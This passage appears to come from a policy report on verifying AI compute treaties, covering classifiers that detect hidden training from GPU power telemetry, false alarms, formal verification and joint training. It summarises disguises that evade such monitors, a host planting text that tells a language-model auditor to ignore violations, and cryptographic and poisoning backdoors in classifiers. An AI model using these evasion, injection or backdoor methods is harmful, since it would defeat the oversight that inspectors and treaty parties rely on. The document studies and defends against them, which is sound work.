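Nvidia's chips already report most of the readings such a device could use. A standard software interface called NVML gives each chip's power draw, temperature, clock speeds, memory use and the share of time the chip was busy. (Nvidia labels the last reading "utilization", although a busy chip can be far below its peak arithmetic rate.) The inspector could also clamp a probe around the chip's power cable. The probe measures only electric current, but it takes readings far more often than NVML and does not depend on the host's software.

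The device would cut the readings into short windows, perhaps 30 seconds long, and calculate a few features of each window, such as the average power and how regularly the power rises and falls. Training repeats the same step many thousands of times. In each step, the chips run data through the model (the forward pass), work out how each weight should change (the backward pass) and update the weights. Inference needs only the forward pass.

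*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports that the backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training uses roughly three times as much energy as inference on the same amount of text. But the device has no data on how much text the chips processed, so it has to look for patterns in the readings instead. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that the weight update is the clearest sign of training, because it causes a brief, deep dip in power.

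To raise a flag for "training above the limit", the device would then add up the chip time labeled as training, convert it into operations and compare the total with the limit. Small classification errors accumulate in this total. Suppose 20,000 chips run only inference for 90 days, and the classifier mislabels 3 percent of the 30-second windows as training. If each chip performs 10^15 FLOP per second at 40 percent utilization, every mislabeled window adds 1.2 × 10^16 FLOP. The chips produce about 5.2 billion windows over the 90 days, so the host would appear to have done about 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP of training, almost a fifth of a 10^25 FLOP limit.

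The device also has to work out which chips belong to the same training run. Otherwise, two permitted runs of 6 × 10^24 FLOP would look like one run above the limit. Reinforcement learning also makes the calculation harder, because the model produces many answers and then learns from the better ones, so much of the work looks like inference. The experiments described below tested only whether a classifier can recognize training, not whether a device can do the whole calculation correctly.

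### Thresholds, trained classifiers and language models

The simplest device would use a fixed threshold, for example raising a flag if a rack's average power stayed above 90 percent of its maximum for 24 hours. It would only need to store a few numbers and compare them with the readings, so even the 1970s processor in the Princeton warhead detector could run the program. But a popular inference service might cross the same threshold, and a host could train below it by running the chips more slowly. A fixed threshold is better suited to checking that chips are switched off.

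Researchers build a trained classifier by giving a program many labeled examples of AI training and other workloads. Most of the recent studies use a random forest, a large set of decision trees. Each tree is a branching series of simple tests, such as whether the power varied by more than a certain amount, and the forest combines the trees' results. Rahman and Tajdari's forest has 400 trees. If each tree contained 1,000 tests and each test took 10 bytes, the forest would fit in 4 megabytes and need only a few thousand comparisons per window. The parties could check every comparison, but it would be hard to say why a particular test is there, because no person chose the tests individually.

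With a fast probe, most of the computation goes into calculating the features. Gargiulo and Kulp took 10 million readings per second, or 50 million for each five-second window. Their results hardly changed when they kept only one reading in 256, so a fairly modest processor might be enough.

A language-model inspector would receive the readings as text, along with written instructions, and produce a verdict. The parties could change the question by rewriting the instructions, without training a new classifier. But they would have to put billions of weights, and probably an advanced chip, inside a device that both sides are supposed to trust. Even a small model with 8 billion 16-bit weights takes up 16 gigabytes and in practice needs an AI chip to run at a useful speed.

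All of these devices would process readings that the host may consider harmless. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting hosted by FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety, notes that coarse physical measurements can be an advantage when states worry about leaks. That argument is weaker for a fast probe, because attackers in experiments cited by Gargiulo and Kulp recovered even a model's weights from physical signals.

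### How well classifiers recognize training

Rahman and Tajdari collected nine NVML readings per second during 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia GPU. Their classifier correctly classified 98.2 percent of 30-second windows. It caught 98.9 percent of the windows with training and wrongly flagged 3.06 percent of the others. When the researchers left one type of GPU out of the classifier's examples and then tested on that type, accuracy on undisguised work was above 99 percent.

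Gargiulo and Kulp put a probe on a single Nvidia H200 and made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier sorted the recordings into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models not among its examples. The test somewhat favored the classifier, because every training recording contained at least one complete weight update. In a very large run, a single update can take longer than five seconds, so a real device might need longer recordings.

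Neither team assumed that the host was honest. Rahman and Tajdari let the host control all the software and disguise its work, but they assumed that tamper-resistant hardware would stop it from forging the readings. This is a large assumption, because on current chips the readings pass through software that the host controls. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided it by giving the probe to the auditor, so the host could fool the classifier only by changing the work. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores a harder case, in which the inspector trusts neither the chip nor the computer that controls it and relies on how quickly the chip completes certain tasks.

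Disguises generally change the rhythm or intensity of training, or mix it with permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise over five rounds. In each test, they trained the classifier on all the families but one and checked whether it caught the one they had left out. Average detection was 95.2 percent for disguises designed without knowing how the classifier worked. When the designers did know, detection fell to between 43 and 87 percent.

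Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier caught at least 99 percent of the recordings for three unfamiliar disguises, but only 48 to 88 percent for a fourth. The researchers then added a rule for detecting the dip in power, which raised the last figure to at least 98 percent. Because they added the rule to deal with that disguise, the improvement is weak evidence that the classifier would catch a new one. The four disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so the host would need roughly 1.4 to 3.3 times as much chip time for the same run.

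Rahman and Tajdari call it a "disaster scenario" when a developer obtains the classifier, but this is normal for a verdict-only sensor, because certification gives the host access to the classifier. The host could also build a copy and practice evading it in private. In the study, attacks designed with this knowledge initially evaded the classifier up to 94 percent of the time. Retraining on those attacks restored detection to 100 percent, but under a treaty every retrained version would have to be authenticated and certified again. The 43 to 87 percent range is therefore a better guide than the headline accuracy of 98.2 percent to how the classifier would perform against unfamiliar attacks under a treaty.

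Disguised training may be easier to detect when it uses more chips. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught at least 99.6 percent of disguised training that ran on several GPUs, because the traffic between them provides further clues. This is encouraging, since leading models train on thousands of chips, but the largest test used eight.

### Checking the work against a declaration

A device can also check whether the chips are doing the work the host declared, instead of looking for training. Tom Kimpson, who had earlier led the study of power totals, tested this approach on one H200 in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026). Kimpson fitted a program only to recordings of declared work: an idle chip and the two stages of inference, prefill (in which the model reads a prompt) and decode (in which it writes the answer). The program flags anything unlike these recordings,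 so it needs no examples of cheating.

The method flagged at least 99.9 percent of the windows with hidden training, across five kinds of disguise. To simulate continuous monitoring, Kimpson raised an alarm only if three of five consecutive windows looked suspicious. He hid 188 episodes of training in a day of recordings, and the monitor caught all of them, typically within three seconds. It raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The host in this experiment could run any software but could not touch the probe, and its disguises did not adapt to the detector.

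These are strong results for a small test. The model had 168 million weights, far fewer than the leading models have, and all the declared work came from that one model. A commercial data center serves many models under changing demand, and the inspector would need recordings of every permitted kind of work. When Kimpson left prefill out of the recordings, the program flagged all prefill. When the recordings came from a single session, the program also flagged 29 percent of decode windows from other days.

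As with the templates in warhead inspections, the inspector has to know that the recordings are genuine. If the host trains a model while the inspector records supposedly declared work, the monitor may learn to accept training. In one test, training made up only about 5 percent of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, yet the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training and raised no extra alarms on declared work. Kimpson recommends that the inspector witness the recordings and later test the monitor on known examples of training. These examples have to closely resemble the hidden training, because the monitor in that test still caught ordinary training.

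Kimpson also found that classifiers can fail on workloads that differ from the examples they learned from. He tested two published versions of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier on his own recordings from an H200. The version that had learned from disguised training labeled all of the prefill as training. The other mislabeled only 2.4 percent of the prefill but missed one hidden training run entirely. The two teams recorded and filtered the current differently, which may explain part of the failure. A treaty device would face similar differences between sites, so its designers should test it on each site's equipment and workloads.

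### Language models as inspectors

Hausenloy and Li built a language-model inspector for a demonstration called the Verifier Challenge. Cankaya describes it as a version of Anthropic's Claude that reads a recording of a chip's power, utilization, memory, clock and temperature. It returns a verdict, a confidence level and the signals that support the verdict. In the demonstration, it judged whether the chip was training or running a model and estimated the model's size. Cankaya does not report its accuracy, the number of test runs or whether the demonstration assumed an honest host. His account is therefore evidence that such an inspector can be built, but not that it works reliably.

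The inspector also outputs more than a flag. A confidence level from 1 to 100 can add as much as 6.6 bits, and a list of supporting signals could reveal how the host runs its chips. The list would help an inspector judge a doubtful verdict, but the host would probably want the device to withhold it.

Antony Rowstron of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British research funder, designed a system with much tighter control over the output (*Agentic Witnessing*, 2026). A language model examines private files, and a simple filter blocks any answer other than True, False, Unsure or Error. The auditing program would run in protected hardware, which is supposed to keep even the computer's owner from altering it.

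Each answer carries at most two bits, so 40 answers can reveal no more than 80 bits. Rowstron argues that this limit protects secrets such as a 256-bit encryption key. That holds for one session, but four sessions could carry 320 bits, so the host would also have to limit the number of sessions.

Rowstron tested the auditor on public code from 21 computer science papers. A separate program acted as the inspector, asking a series of questions and drawing conclusions from the answers, including whether the code implemented the system in the paper and whether there was good evidence that it had produced the published results. When Rowstron deliberately supplied the wrong paper, the conclusion was "no" every time. With the right papers, five conclusions were not the expected "yes", but he looked at the code and judged them correct.

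The system was less consistent on vaguer questions, such as whether the code was of production quality. These questions concerned only the code, so swapping the paper should not have changed the answers. Yet 18 of the 63 conclusions (about 29 percent) changed between the two experiments. This is a reason to use narrow questions with clear criteria in a treaty.

The tests are only indirect evidence for data center monitoring. They used code instead of telemetry, and nobody had altered the code to deceive the auditor. Rowstron's computer lacked the protected hardware, so he simulated it in software. The auditor also sent material to Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which ran outside the computer. A state could hardly allow its secrets to be sent out this way. A small model could run inside the protected hardware, but Rowstron expects it to be less capable.

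Rowstron's design does account for a dishonest host, which could plant text in its files telling the language model to ignore violations. The host commits to a hash of every file before the audit, and both sides sign a log of what the model read, so a successful trick would leave evidence, though Rowstron does not claim to prevent one. But only the host can decrypt the detailed log, and Rowstron relies on courts or contracts to make it do so. Rival states have no court that could compel the host, so their treaty would have to require it to open the log under agreed conditions.

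### Why most flags could be false

Even a very accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose the host's jobs run for a combined 100,000 hours, and five of those hours contain a violation. A device that detects 90 percent of violations will catch 4.5 of the five on average. If it also wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the other 99,995 hours, it will raise about 100 false alarms, and only about 4 percent of its flags will be real.

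A false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent is optimistic. Rahman and Tajdari measured 3.06 percent per 30-second window, though a device that combined many windows before raising a flag might have a lower or higher rate. Kimpson's monitor raised one alarm in 8.8 hours, but the chip was idle for almost all of that time. The test included less than half an hour of declared inference, and although no alarms occurred during it, the true rate could still be as high as 6.3 per hour. To show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 hours, researchers would need about 3,000 hours of permitted work without a false alarm.

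The parties can adjust how readily the device raises a flag. The table shows how this could change the example. The detection rates are illustrative and do not come from any of the studies.

| Rule for raising a flag | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 0.1% false alarms | 4.5 | 100 | 4% |
| 90% detection, 3% false alarms | 4.5 | 3,000 | 0.15% |
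| 70% detection, 0.01% false alarms | 3.5 | 10 | 26% |
| Two independent tests, each as in the first row | 4.05 | 0.1 | 98% |

A stricter rule for raising flags misses more violations, but that may be acceptable if a forbidden training run lasts for weeks, because the device has many chances to catch it. A looser rule raises more false alarms, and a host could hide violations among them. A reader of Cankaya's proposal on the LessWrong forum, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, worries that inspector agents would flag so many innocent jobs that a cheating host could persuade the other side to disregard the flags.

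### Telling a fault from a violation

A flag might come from a broken sensor, an unusual but permitted job or a forbidden training run. The inspector could often tell which by looking at the detailed readings or the host's code, but the device is designed to hide this information. Cankaya calls this the attribution problem. A host that can blame every flag on a malfunction has less reason to fear detection, but false accusations could destroy the agreement if the inspector treats every malfunction as cheating.

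Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an investigation but does not establish a violation. His monitor was in alarm almost all the time even when the chip's undeclared work had nothing to do with AI, and its score could not distinguish such work from training. A host might also have departed from its declaration by mistake or for a good operational reason.

Cankaya wants the parties to agree beforehand on a series of steps that disclose progressively more until they can tell whether an error or cheating caused the flag. He leaves the details open, but the parties might first test the sensor with a known job. If it works, a second device could analyze the same readings. The host might then disclose when the suspicious job ran and what kind of job it was, and later repeat part of it on a computer that both sides control. An inspector would visit or see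 the underlying data only if these steps failed to explain the flag. This would fit the lesson AMC Insights (2026) draws from past arms control, that continuous monitoring should be the main layer and on-site inspections the backstop.

The treaty also has to cover a host that refuses to take the next step. The RAND paper by Baker and colleagues notes that parties could presume that a refusal indicates a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation, or make the refusal itself a violation. Either rule would keep a host from avoiding consequences by refusing, but it is fair only if the treaty limits what the inspector can demand. Otherwise, an inspector could use a false alarm to ask for the host's most valuable secrets and treat a refusal as proof of guilt. For measures that can also be used to punish a violator, Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement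 action, which would make it harder for one state to act alone on an ambiguous finding.

Repeating the measurement is the least intrusive response to a flag. The last row of the table shows how much this helps if the two results are independent, but in practice they often are not. If 10 of the 100 false alarms come from permitted jobs that always look like training, the second test will flag those 10 again, and only about 29 percent of the remaining flags will be real. A host running a forbidden job could also stop it after seeing the first flag. It would therefore be better to run the second test on different readings from the same period, such as temperature and memory use in addition to power.

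The parties could also agree on a budget for faults. Cankaya proposes one partly to protect the host, because a rigged device can leak secrets through deliberate faults. But a budget does little to reveal a few violations. If the device raises 100 false alarms on average, the total will usually vary by about 10 in either direction by chance, and the 4.5 additional flags from real violations would be too few to distinguish from this variation. A budget can expose a malfunctioning device or large-scale cheating, but the parties would still need a way to examine individual flags.

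Sealed records would let them do so afterwards. The device could keep its readings in the host's building and give the inspector only a hash commitment, much as the network taps described later do with traffic. Nine two-byte NVML readings per second from each of 20,000 chips come to about 11 terabytes a year, which is easy to store. But a fast probe taking 10 million two-byte readings per second would produce about 1.7 terabytes a day for each chip, so the device could keep only samples or the minutes around a flag.

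Records can show that the device miscalculated or that someone altered the readings later. They may not explain an unusual job, because they contain the same ambiguous readings the classifier used. The parties would then need the host's code or data. If another closed device examines the code or data and releases a second flag, the inspector again has to decide whether to believe it. A second verdict is most useful if its device uses different evidence and comes from a different supplier.

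### When assurance requires exposure

An essay in War on the Rocks, an American publication on defense and foreign policy, considers what happens when states try to remove this remaining doubt. Its example is an agreement between the United States and China that requires each side to declare large training runs in advance. The essay argues that an inspector who wants more certainty will ask for more information, which may reveal valuable secrets. If the host limits the information, some doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the treaty can use that doubt to demand still more.

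The essay compares this with the nuclear test ban talks of 1963, when seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake. The United States wanted seven on-site inspections a year, the Soviet Union offered three, and the treaty that followed did not cover underground tests. Both numbers were political judgments about how much doubt was acceptable. With a workload classifier, the parties similarly have to decide how many of its flags the inspector may investigate.

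Even without an investigation, narrow results can reveal information over time. The essay warns that a series of compliance reports might show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially when combined with satellite images, power records and job advertisements. The host also has to consider what better, future AI systems might infer from the same reports. This concern applies more to compute totals and detailed declarations than to a bare flag.

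The essay proposes a safeguard called "filterability", which means that the monitoring system should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else it picks up, and the host should be able to verify what the system collected, kept and disclosed. A verdict-only sensor is an attempt to do this in hardware, but an inspection prompted by a flag can still expose what the sensor filtered out. In the example with 100,000 workload-hours, investigating every flag would mean examining about 100 innocent jobs to find four or five violations.

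The argument is weaker when the classifier improves, because the inspector can then gain assurance without seeing more. If engineers cut the false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.01 percent without using more readings or missing more violations, the number of innocent jobs under investigation would fall from about 100 to 10. The inspector would have more reason to believe each flag, and the host would have to reveal less.

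## Whether rivals can trust the same machine-learning classifier

The host and the inspector must both accept a workload classifier before its flags can serve as evidence, and each has reason to suspect one that the other trained. The host could train a classifier to label a particular pattern of power use as inference, then run forbidden training that produces that pattern. The inspector could train one to flag military jobs that the treaty does not cover. Either could do this without adding suspicious code, because a learned model's behavior comes from its weights.

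### A ratio test and a neural network

The AVNG warhead detector checked whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1. The specification for this check fits on one line, and a reviewer can find the instruction that makes the comparison and confirm that 0.099 passes and 0.101 fails. Calculating the ratio from a spectrum takes more code, which may contain mistakes, but reviewers can trace a mistake to a particular step. Outside researchers did this when they found that the UK-Norway barrier's program handled background radiation poorly.

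Suppose that a small neural network instead labels each 30-second window of power readings. It takes 20 features of the window, x, and calculates

y = w · max(0, Wx + b) + c.

Here W is a table of 64 × 20 weights, b and w are lists of 64 numbers each, and c is a single number. The "max" step, which engineers call a ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. The device labels the window as training if y is positive. The program is short, and reviewers can check it as thoroughly as the ratio test. But the network also contains 1,409 learned numbers, and reviewers have no document that specifies what each one should be. The training process produced these values because together they gave mostly correct labels for the examples.

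The stage-by-stage authentication that Brotz and colleagues propose therefore fails at its first step, comparing the design with a list of requirements. The later steps still work, but they only show that the device contains a model whose behavior nobody has confirmed.

### Four questions about a classifier

It helps to divide trust in the classifier into four questions, since a tool that answers one may be useless for another.

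| Question | Tools | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Are these the agreed weights? | Hash of the installed model | The parties agreed on a bad model |
| Did the device run them? | Hardware attestation, proofs of execution, or repeating the calculation on another device | The model is bad, or the readings are false |
| Do they behave well on ordinary inputs? | Joint test sets | The host runs something unlike the tests |
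| Do they hide a response to special inputs? | Formal verification of small models, control over the training | The model is too large, or the special input lies outside the range of the proof |

The first question is easy to answer, because changing a single weight changes the hash. The second is more about hardware than machine learning, and it also arises for the ratio test.

To answer the third, each side could collect recordings of training and other work, give the other a hash of the collection, and reveal the recordings only after both sides have fixed the classifier's weights. Neither side could then tune the classifier to the other's tests.

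Such tests are almost useless for the fourth question. If a classifier misbehaves on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have only a 1 percent chance of including such an input. A host that planted the response would also choose a trigger that never occurs by accident.

### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification replaces sampling with a proof that covers every input in a chosen range. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes local robustness as the most widely studied property. To verify this property for a workload classifier, the parties would take a recording that it correctly labels as training and let every feature vary by up to, say, 1 percent. A proof would show that no combination of these changes alters the label.

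The leading tools calculate a range for each number inside the network. In a simple example from Vorobyov and Ilyushin, two inputs, p and q, each lie between −1 and 1, and the first layer calculates p + q and p − q. Both results lie between −2 and 2. If the next layer adds them, a tool that treats them as independent gets a range of −4 to 4. The true range is −2 to 2, because q cancels out and leaves 2p. Better methods track such connections and get tighter ranges.

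If the final range lies entirely above zero, the label cannot change and the proof is complete. Otherwise, the tool has to split the problem into cases, for example by whether each ReLU outputs zero or a positive number. The network above has 64 ReLUs, which gives 2^64 combinations. Tools can usually rule out most of these quickly, but the problem is NP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every network.

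An annual competition shows what the tools can do now. The table lists some of the problems described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

| Network | Number of parameters | Property to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000–4,000 | A safety condition holds for every state in a bounded region |
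| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | Every point in a 30-dimensional box gets the same label |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | The advice meets set conditions over ranges of five inputs |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label survives tiny changes to every pixel |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | The label survives changes to some or all pixels |

The winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples to 1,182. A network with 1,409 parameters and 20 inputs is small by the competition's standards, so formal verification is realistic for a power-based classifier. It is unrealistic for a language-model inspector, because a model with 8 billion weights is 58 times as large as the competition's largest network and about 100,000 times as large as its transformers, which have the same basic architecture as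 language models. Vorobyov and Ilyushin identify GPU memory as the practical limit. They cut peak memory use by 34 to 39 percent on some networks by spreading the weights over two GPUs, but that is far too little to make up for the difference in size.

Choosing a property worth proving is harder. A proof that covers changes of 1 percent around known recordings does not cover a disguise that completely alters the rhythm of training. Some competition problems concern broader rules, such as monotonicity, where a larger input must never produce a smaller output. The parties could require that a deeper periodic dip in power never lowers the training score if the other features stay the same. Such rules would exclude some hidden responses across the whole range of inputs, but somebody has to think of each rule.

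The two sides also have to trust the verification tool. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. The runner-up had no such errors, although its developers had an AI system write it over two months. Rivals could each run their own tool, but it would be better if the tool wrote out its proof so that a much simpler program could check it. Ladner and colleagues name this as a long-term goal for the competition. They also point out that many tools treat arithmetic as exact while real processors round numbers, so a result very close to the boundary can differ between machines.

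### Undetectable backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden response that someone with a secret key can trigger by slightly changing an input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some cases no practical method can detect one. Its theorems differ in how much they assume the person looking for the backdoor can see.

One theorem applies to any classifier, but only if the examiner can submit inputs and see the answers without reading the weights. It assumes, as nearly all modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning calculations that are easy to perform but infeasible to reverse. If so, an examiner without the key cannot feasibly find even one input on which the original and backdoored classifiers give different answers. Seeing some triggered inputs does not help anyone make new ones. This confirms that treaty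 partners cannot settle the fourth question with any joint test set. But they would also have the weights, and the theorem does not guarantee that a backdoor stays hidden from someone who reads them.

The stronger result covers examiners who have the weights, the training data and the random numbers that the trainer claims to have used. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for two types of network with one hidden layer, in which the hidden weights are random and training adjusts only the output layer. For networks that use cosine functions, the proof assumes that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard, an assumption that some encryption designed to resist quantum computers also relies on. For networks that use ReLUs, it assumes that a statistical problem called sparse PCA is hard. The attacker can follow the agreed training procedure on the agreed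 data and needs to control only the random numbers.

This result is serious for a treaty because even complete access to the finished model may not reveal a backdoor. But Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept because engineers usually train all the layers of a network, and the paper leaves open whether such a backdoor would survive that. The guarantee also requires a large number of input features. Lattice problems in 20 dimensions are easy for an ordinary computer, so a classifier with 20 features is probably too small to conceal a backdoor this way. A network that takes in millions of raw power measurements would give an attacker much more room to hide one.

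The parties can also refuse any classifier that they cannot prove robust, an option that a bank or a hospital buying a model may not have. A sound proof rules out every trigger within its range, even if no one could have detected the backdoor by other means. The theorem implies that proofs will fail or take too long for some networks, and the parties would reject those.

Training a network so that proofs succeed can make it much less accurate. In the competition report, a network that sorts small photographs into ten categories was trained to withstand changes of up to 2 brightness levels out of 255. It labeled 83.5 percent of the test images correctly, and the winning tool could certify 66.0 percent. For a network trained to withstand changes of up to 8 levels, the figures were 57.2 and 35.5 percent. Photographs are harder to classify than 20 power features, so the loss may be smaller for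 a workload classifier, but the parties would have to measure it.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Further training may not remove a backdoor. The 2022 paper proves that anyone can convert a network into an equivalent one that the standard training method leaves unchanged. Another remedy is to run the classifier on several copies of each input, each with random noise added, and combine the answers. This works only if the noise is larger than the change that triggers the backdoor, and an attacker who knows the noise level can plan a larger change.

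*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives a more reliable method for certain tasks. Its example is a program that is supposed to add and subtract numbers (modulo some n) but gives wrong answers for 15 percent of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u and y − u, then add the two results. The random numbers cancel, so the answer should be x + y. All three steps are correct about 61 percent of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this 101 times with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, the chance of an error falls to about 1 percent. An attacker who corrupted the answer for one particular x and y gains nothing, because the program almost never receives that pair.

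The method requires no access to the weights and no assumptions about the suspect model, but the correct answers must follow a suitable pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that it works if the true labels are close to a linear or polynomial function, or to a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. The relationship between a power trace and whether it comes from training may not fit any of these. The 2024 proofs also assume that nature determines how often different inputs occur, whereas in a data center the host determines this by choosing what to run. The method is therefore a promising research direction for treaty classifiers, but the parties could not yet rely on it.

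An attacker can also create a backdoor by poisoning the training data, for instance with mislabeled examples. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that such a backdoor cannot be as well protected as a cryptographic secret if the hidden rule enters the model only through the labels. The poisoned model has to learn the rule from labeled examples, so the attacker cannot plant a rule that is too hard to learn, and a defender with the weights and as many examples can train a model to learn the same rule.

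Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the trigger depended on one secret position in a list of 16 numbers, the backdoored models recognized it with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's reconstruction was 85 to 93 percent accurate. When the trigger depended on all 16 numbers, neither the models nor the reconstruction did better than chance.

However, the defender needs labeled examples of triggered inputs, which would be hard to get under a treaty. A triggered classifier outputs "inference", so nobody investigates, and the readings stay in the host's building. Kaneko also tried using an existing search method to generate examples from the backdoored model. This worked for triggers that combined up to eight secret strings, although it often took about three times as many examples, and it usually failed for ten. The method reconstructs the rule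 rather than detecting that a backdoor exists, so it is most useful to an inspector who already suspects one.

### Training the classifier together

Kaneko lists other ways for a hidden rule to enter a model, including the random numbers used in training, specially designed training inputs and direct changes to the weights. The parties can block most of them by training the classifier jointly.

They would first agree on the recordings, the labels and the training program, and exchange hashes of all three. Next, they would draw the random seed, the number from which the program generates all its other random choices. Each side picks a secret number and gives the other side a hash of it. Both then reveal their numbers and combine them, much as the two sides jointly created a signing key in Sandia's TRIS detector. The 2022 paper suggests a coin-flipping protocol like this because checking that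 the trainer followed the procedure is not enough if the trainer chose the random numbers. The parties should draw the seed last, because a side that already knew the seed could try many small changes to the data until training produced a classifier it liked.

Each side would then run the training on its own computers and compare a hash of the resulting weights with the other side's. If the hashes match, the weights came from the agreed recipe, and neither side has to trust the other's machines. Brotz expects inspections of treaty equipment to be harder and less certain when one party presents a finished system than when both check each stage of its development. Joint training would likewise let both sides check each stage of a model's development.

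The hashes match only if the training is exactly reproducible, and ordinary AI training often is not. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 gives 100,000,000, because the format cannot represent 100,000,001. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. Chips that add numbers in different orders can therefore end up with different weights. The parties could fix the order of every operation or use only whole numbers. Both make training slower, which hardly matters for a network with 1,409 parameters but could be a serious drawback for one with billions.

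The bigger problem is secrecy, because both sides need every recording. They can record openly available models on chips that they buy together, but the host will not hand over power traces from its military work or its newest training methods. A classifier trained without those traces may mislabel such workloads. Even with joint training, an innocent-looking choice of features or examples can create a blind spot. An expert who knew of a disguise that the agreed features could not detect might say nothing and exploit it later. In the 2022 paper, Goldwasser and colleagues similarly note that verified training works when the other party supplies only computing power but is much harder when that party also supplies the expertise.

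### Models small enough to check completely

A simpler model can eliminate the fourth question. If the device reduces each window to five features and rounds each to one of 16 levels, there are only 16^5, or about 1.05 million, possible inputs. The parties can run the classifier on all of them and print the answers as a table, so the classifier cannot contain a hidden response. With 20 features, there would be about 1.2 × 10^24 inputs, and a computer testing a billion a second would need 38 million years to check them all.

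One compromise is a decision tree small enough for reviewers to examine every endpoint. A tree that applies ten yes/no tests in a row has at most 1,024 endpoints. A planted response might show up as an endpoint that labels a very narrow range of readings as inference when the surrounding readings are all labeled training. A forest of 400 such trees could have over 400,000 endpoints, and because the trees' votes are combined, reviewers could no longer tell how the whole forest behaves by reading each tree.

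Rounding and shorter lists of tests make a classifier less accurate, because they discard details that might expose a disguise. A small model also makes it easier for the host to see what to avoid, though certification would give the host the model anyway. For a treaty between rivals, a somewhat less accurate classifier that both sides can examine completely may be more useful than a better one that they cannot. The red-team tests that the parties need for any classifier could also measure how much accuracy they would lose against a determined host.

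### Two classifiers and a rule for disagreement

Each side could supply its own model instead of agreeing on one, and the device would run both on the same readings. This suits Cankaya's strict position that each side should trust only software it made itself or can formally verify. The parties would still need a rule for when the classifiers disagree.

The table uses the earlier example of 100,000 hours of work, including five hours of violations. Each classifier detects 90 percent of violations, has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent and makes errors independently of the others.

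| The device raises a flag if | True flags | False flags | If the host rigged its classifier to miss violations | If the inspector rigged its classifier to send signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either classifier does | 4.95 | 200 | 4.5 true flags remain | The signals get out |
| Both do | 4.05 | 0.1 | No true flags remain | The host's classifier blocks almost all of them |
| Two of three do, including a jointly trained one | 4.9 | 0.3 | 4.05 true flags remain | The other two block almost all of them |

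The inspector will prefer the first rule and the host the second, because each rule protects the side that prefers it from the other side's classifier. The two-of-three rule is the best of these compromises, since neither side can force or suppress a flag alone. But as with repeated measurements, the classifiers' errors will not be independent, especially if all three were trained on similar recordings. Giving each classifier different readings would help, though a classifier with less informative readings will usually be less accurate.

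An inspector might want to keep its own classifier secret so that the host could not practice evading it. The host could limit what the classifier reveals by allowing only one flag a week, but a single flag is enough to reveal whether the host ran a particular military job. Under the two-of-three rule, the secret classifier could not raise that flag unless another classifier agreed, which makes the inspector's request for secrecy more reasonable. The host would still have to keep the secret classifier's individual votes inside the device.

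The classifiers can deter cheating without catching every attempt. Cankaya uses a model from cryptography in which an adversary cheats only if it expects to stay hidden. The adversary is deterred when the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from getting caught exceeds the expected gain. A host that had planted a backdoor in its own classifier would also have to get past at least one classifier it did not control, possibly every hour for weeks. The model assumes that getting caught brings a substantial loss, which depends on how the treaty treats a flag.

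### Retraining after the hardware changes

New chips draw power differently, so even a trustworthy classifier will eventually need replacing, though the 2026 experiments with workload classifiers gave conflicting results on how urgent this is. After every retraining, the parties must settle all four questions again. They need a new hash, new tests and new proofs, because a proof about one set of weights does not apply to another. They also need recordings from the new chips, which the host may own and the inspector may be unable to buy. The inspector would have to witness those recordings, as Kimpson recommends for his monitor.

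A fixed joint procedure would save time, because the two sides would need to examine only the new recordings and rerun the rest. But if a new type of chip arrived every year and approval took three months, the host would have to leave its best hardware idle for a quarter of the year or run it under a classifier that neither side had tested on it. During those months, the treaty could fall back on a cruder sensor, such as a power meter with a low limit, which would reduce how much computing the host could do but would not require a new model.

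## Processing beside the AI chip: secure modules and confidential computing

A workload classifier has to infer from power readings what the chips are doing. A processor inside the server could instead read the instructions and data that enter each AI chip, check them against the treaty's rules and release a signed statement, such as "this model took less than 10^26 FLOP to train". It could check rules that no power meter could, but it would handle the host's model, code and data directly, so a flaw in it could do far more damage.

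Engineers could add a separate module beside the AI chip or rely on confidential computing, a set of security features that manufacturers already build into some AI chips.

### Inside a FlexHEG module

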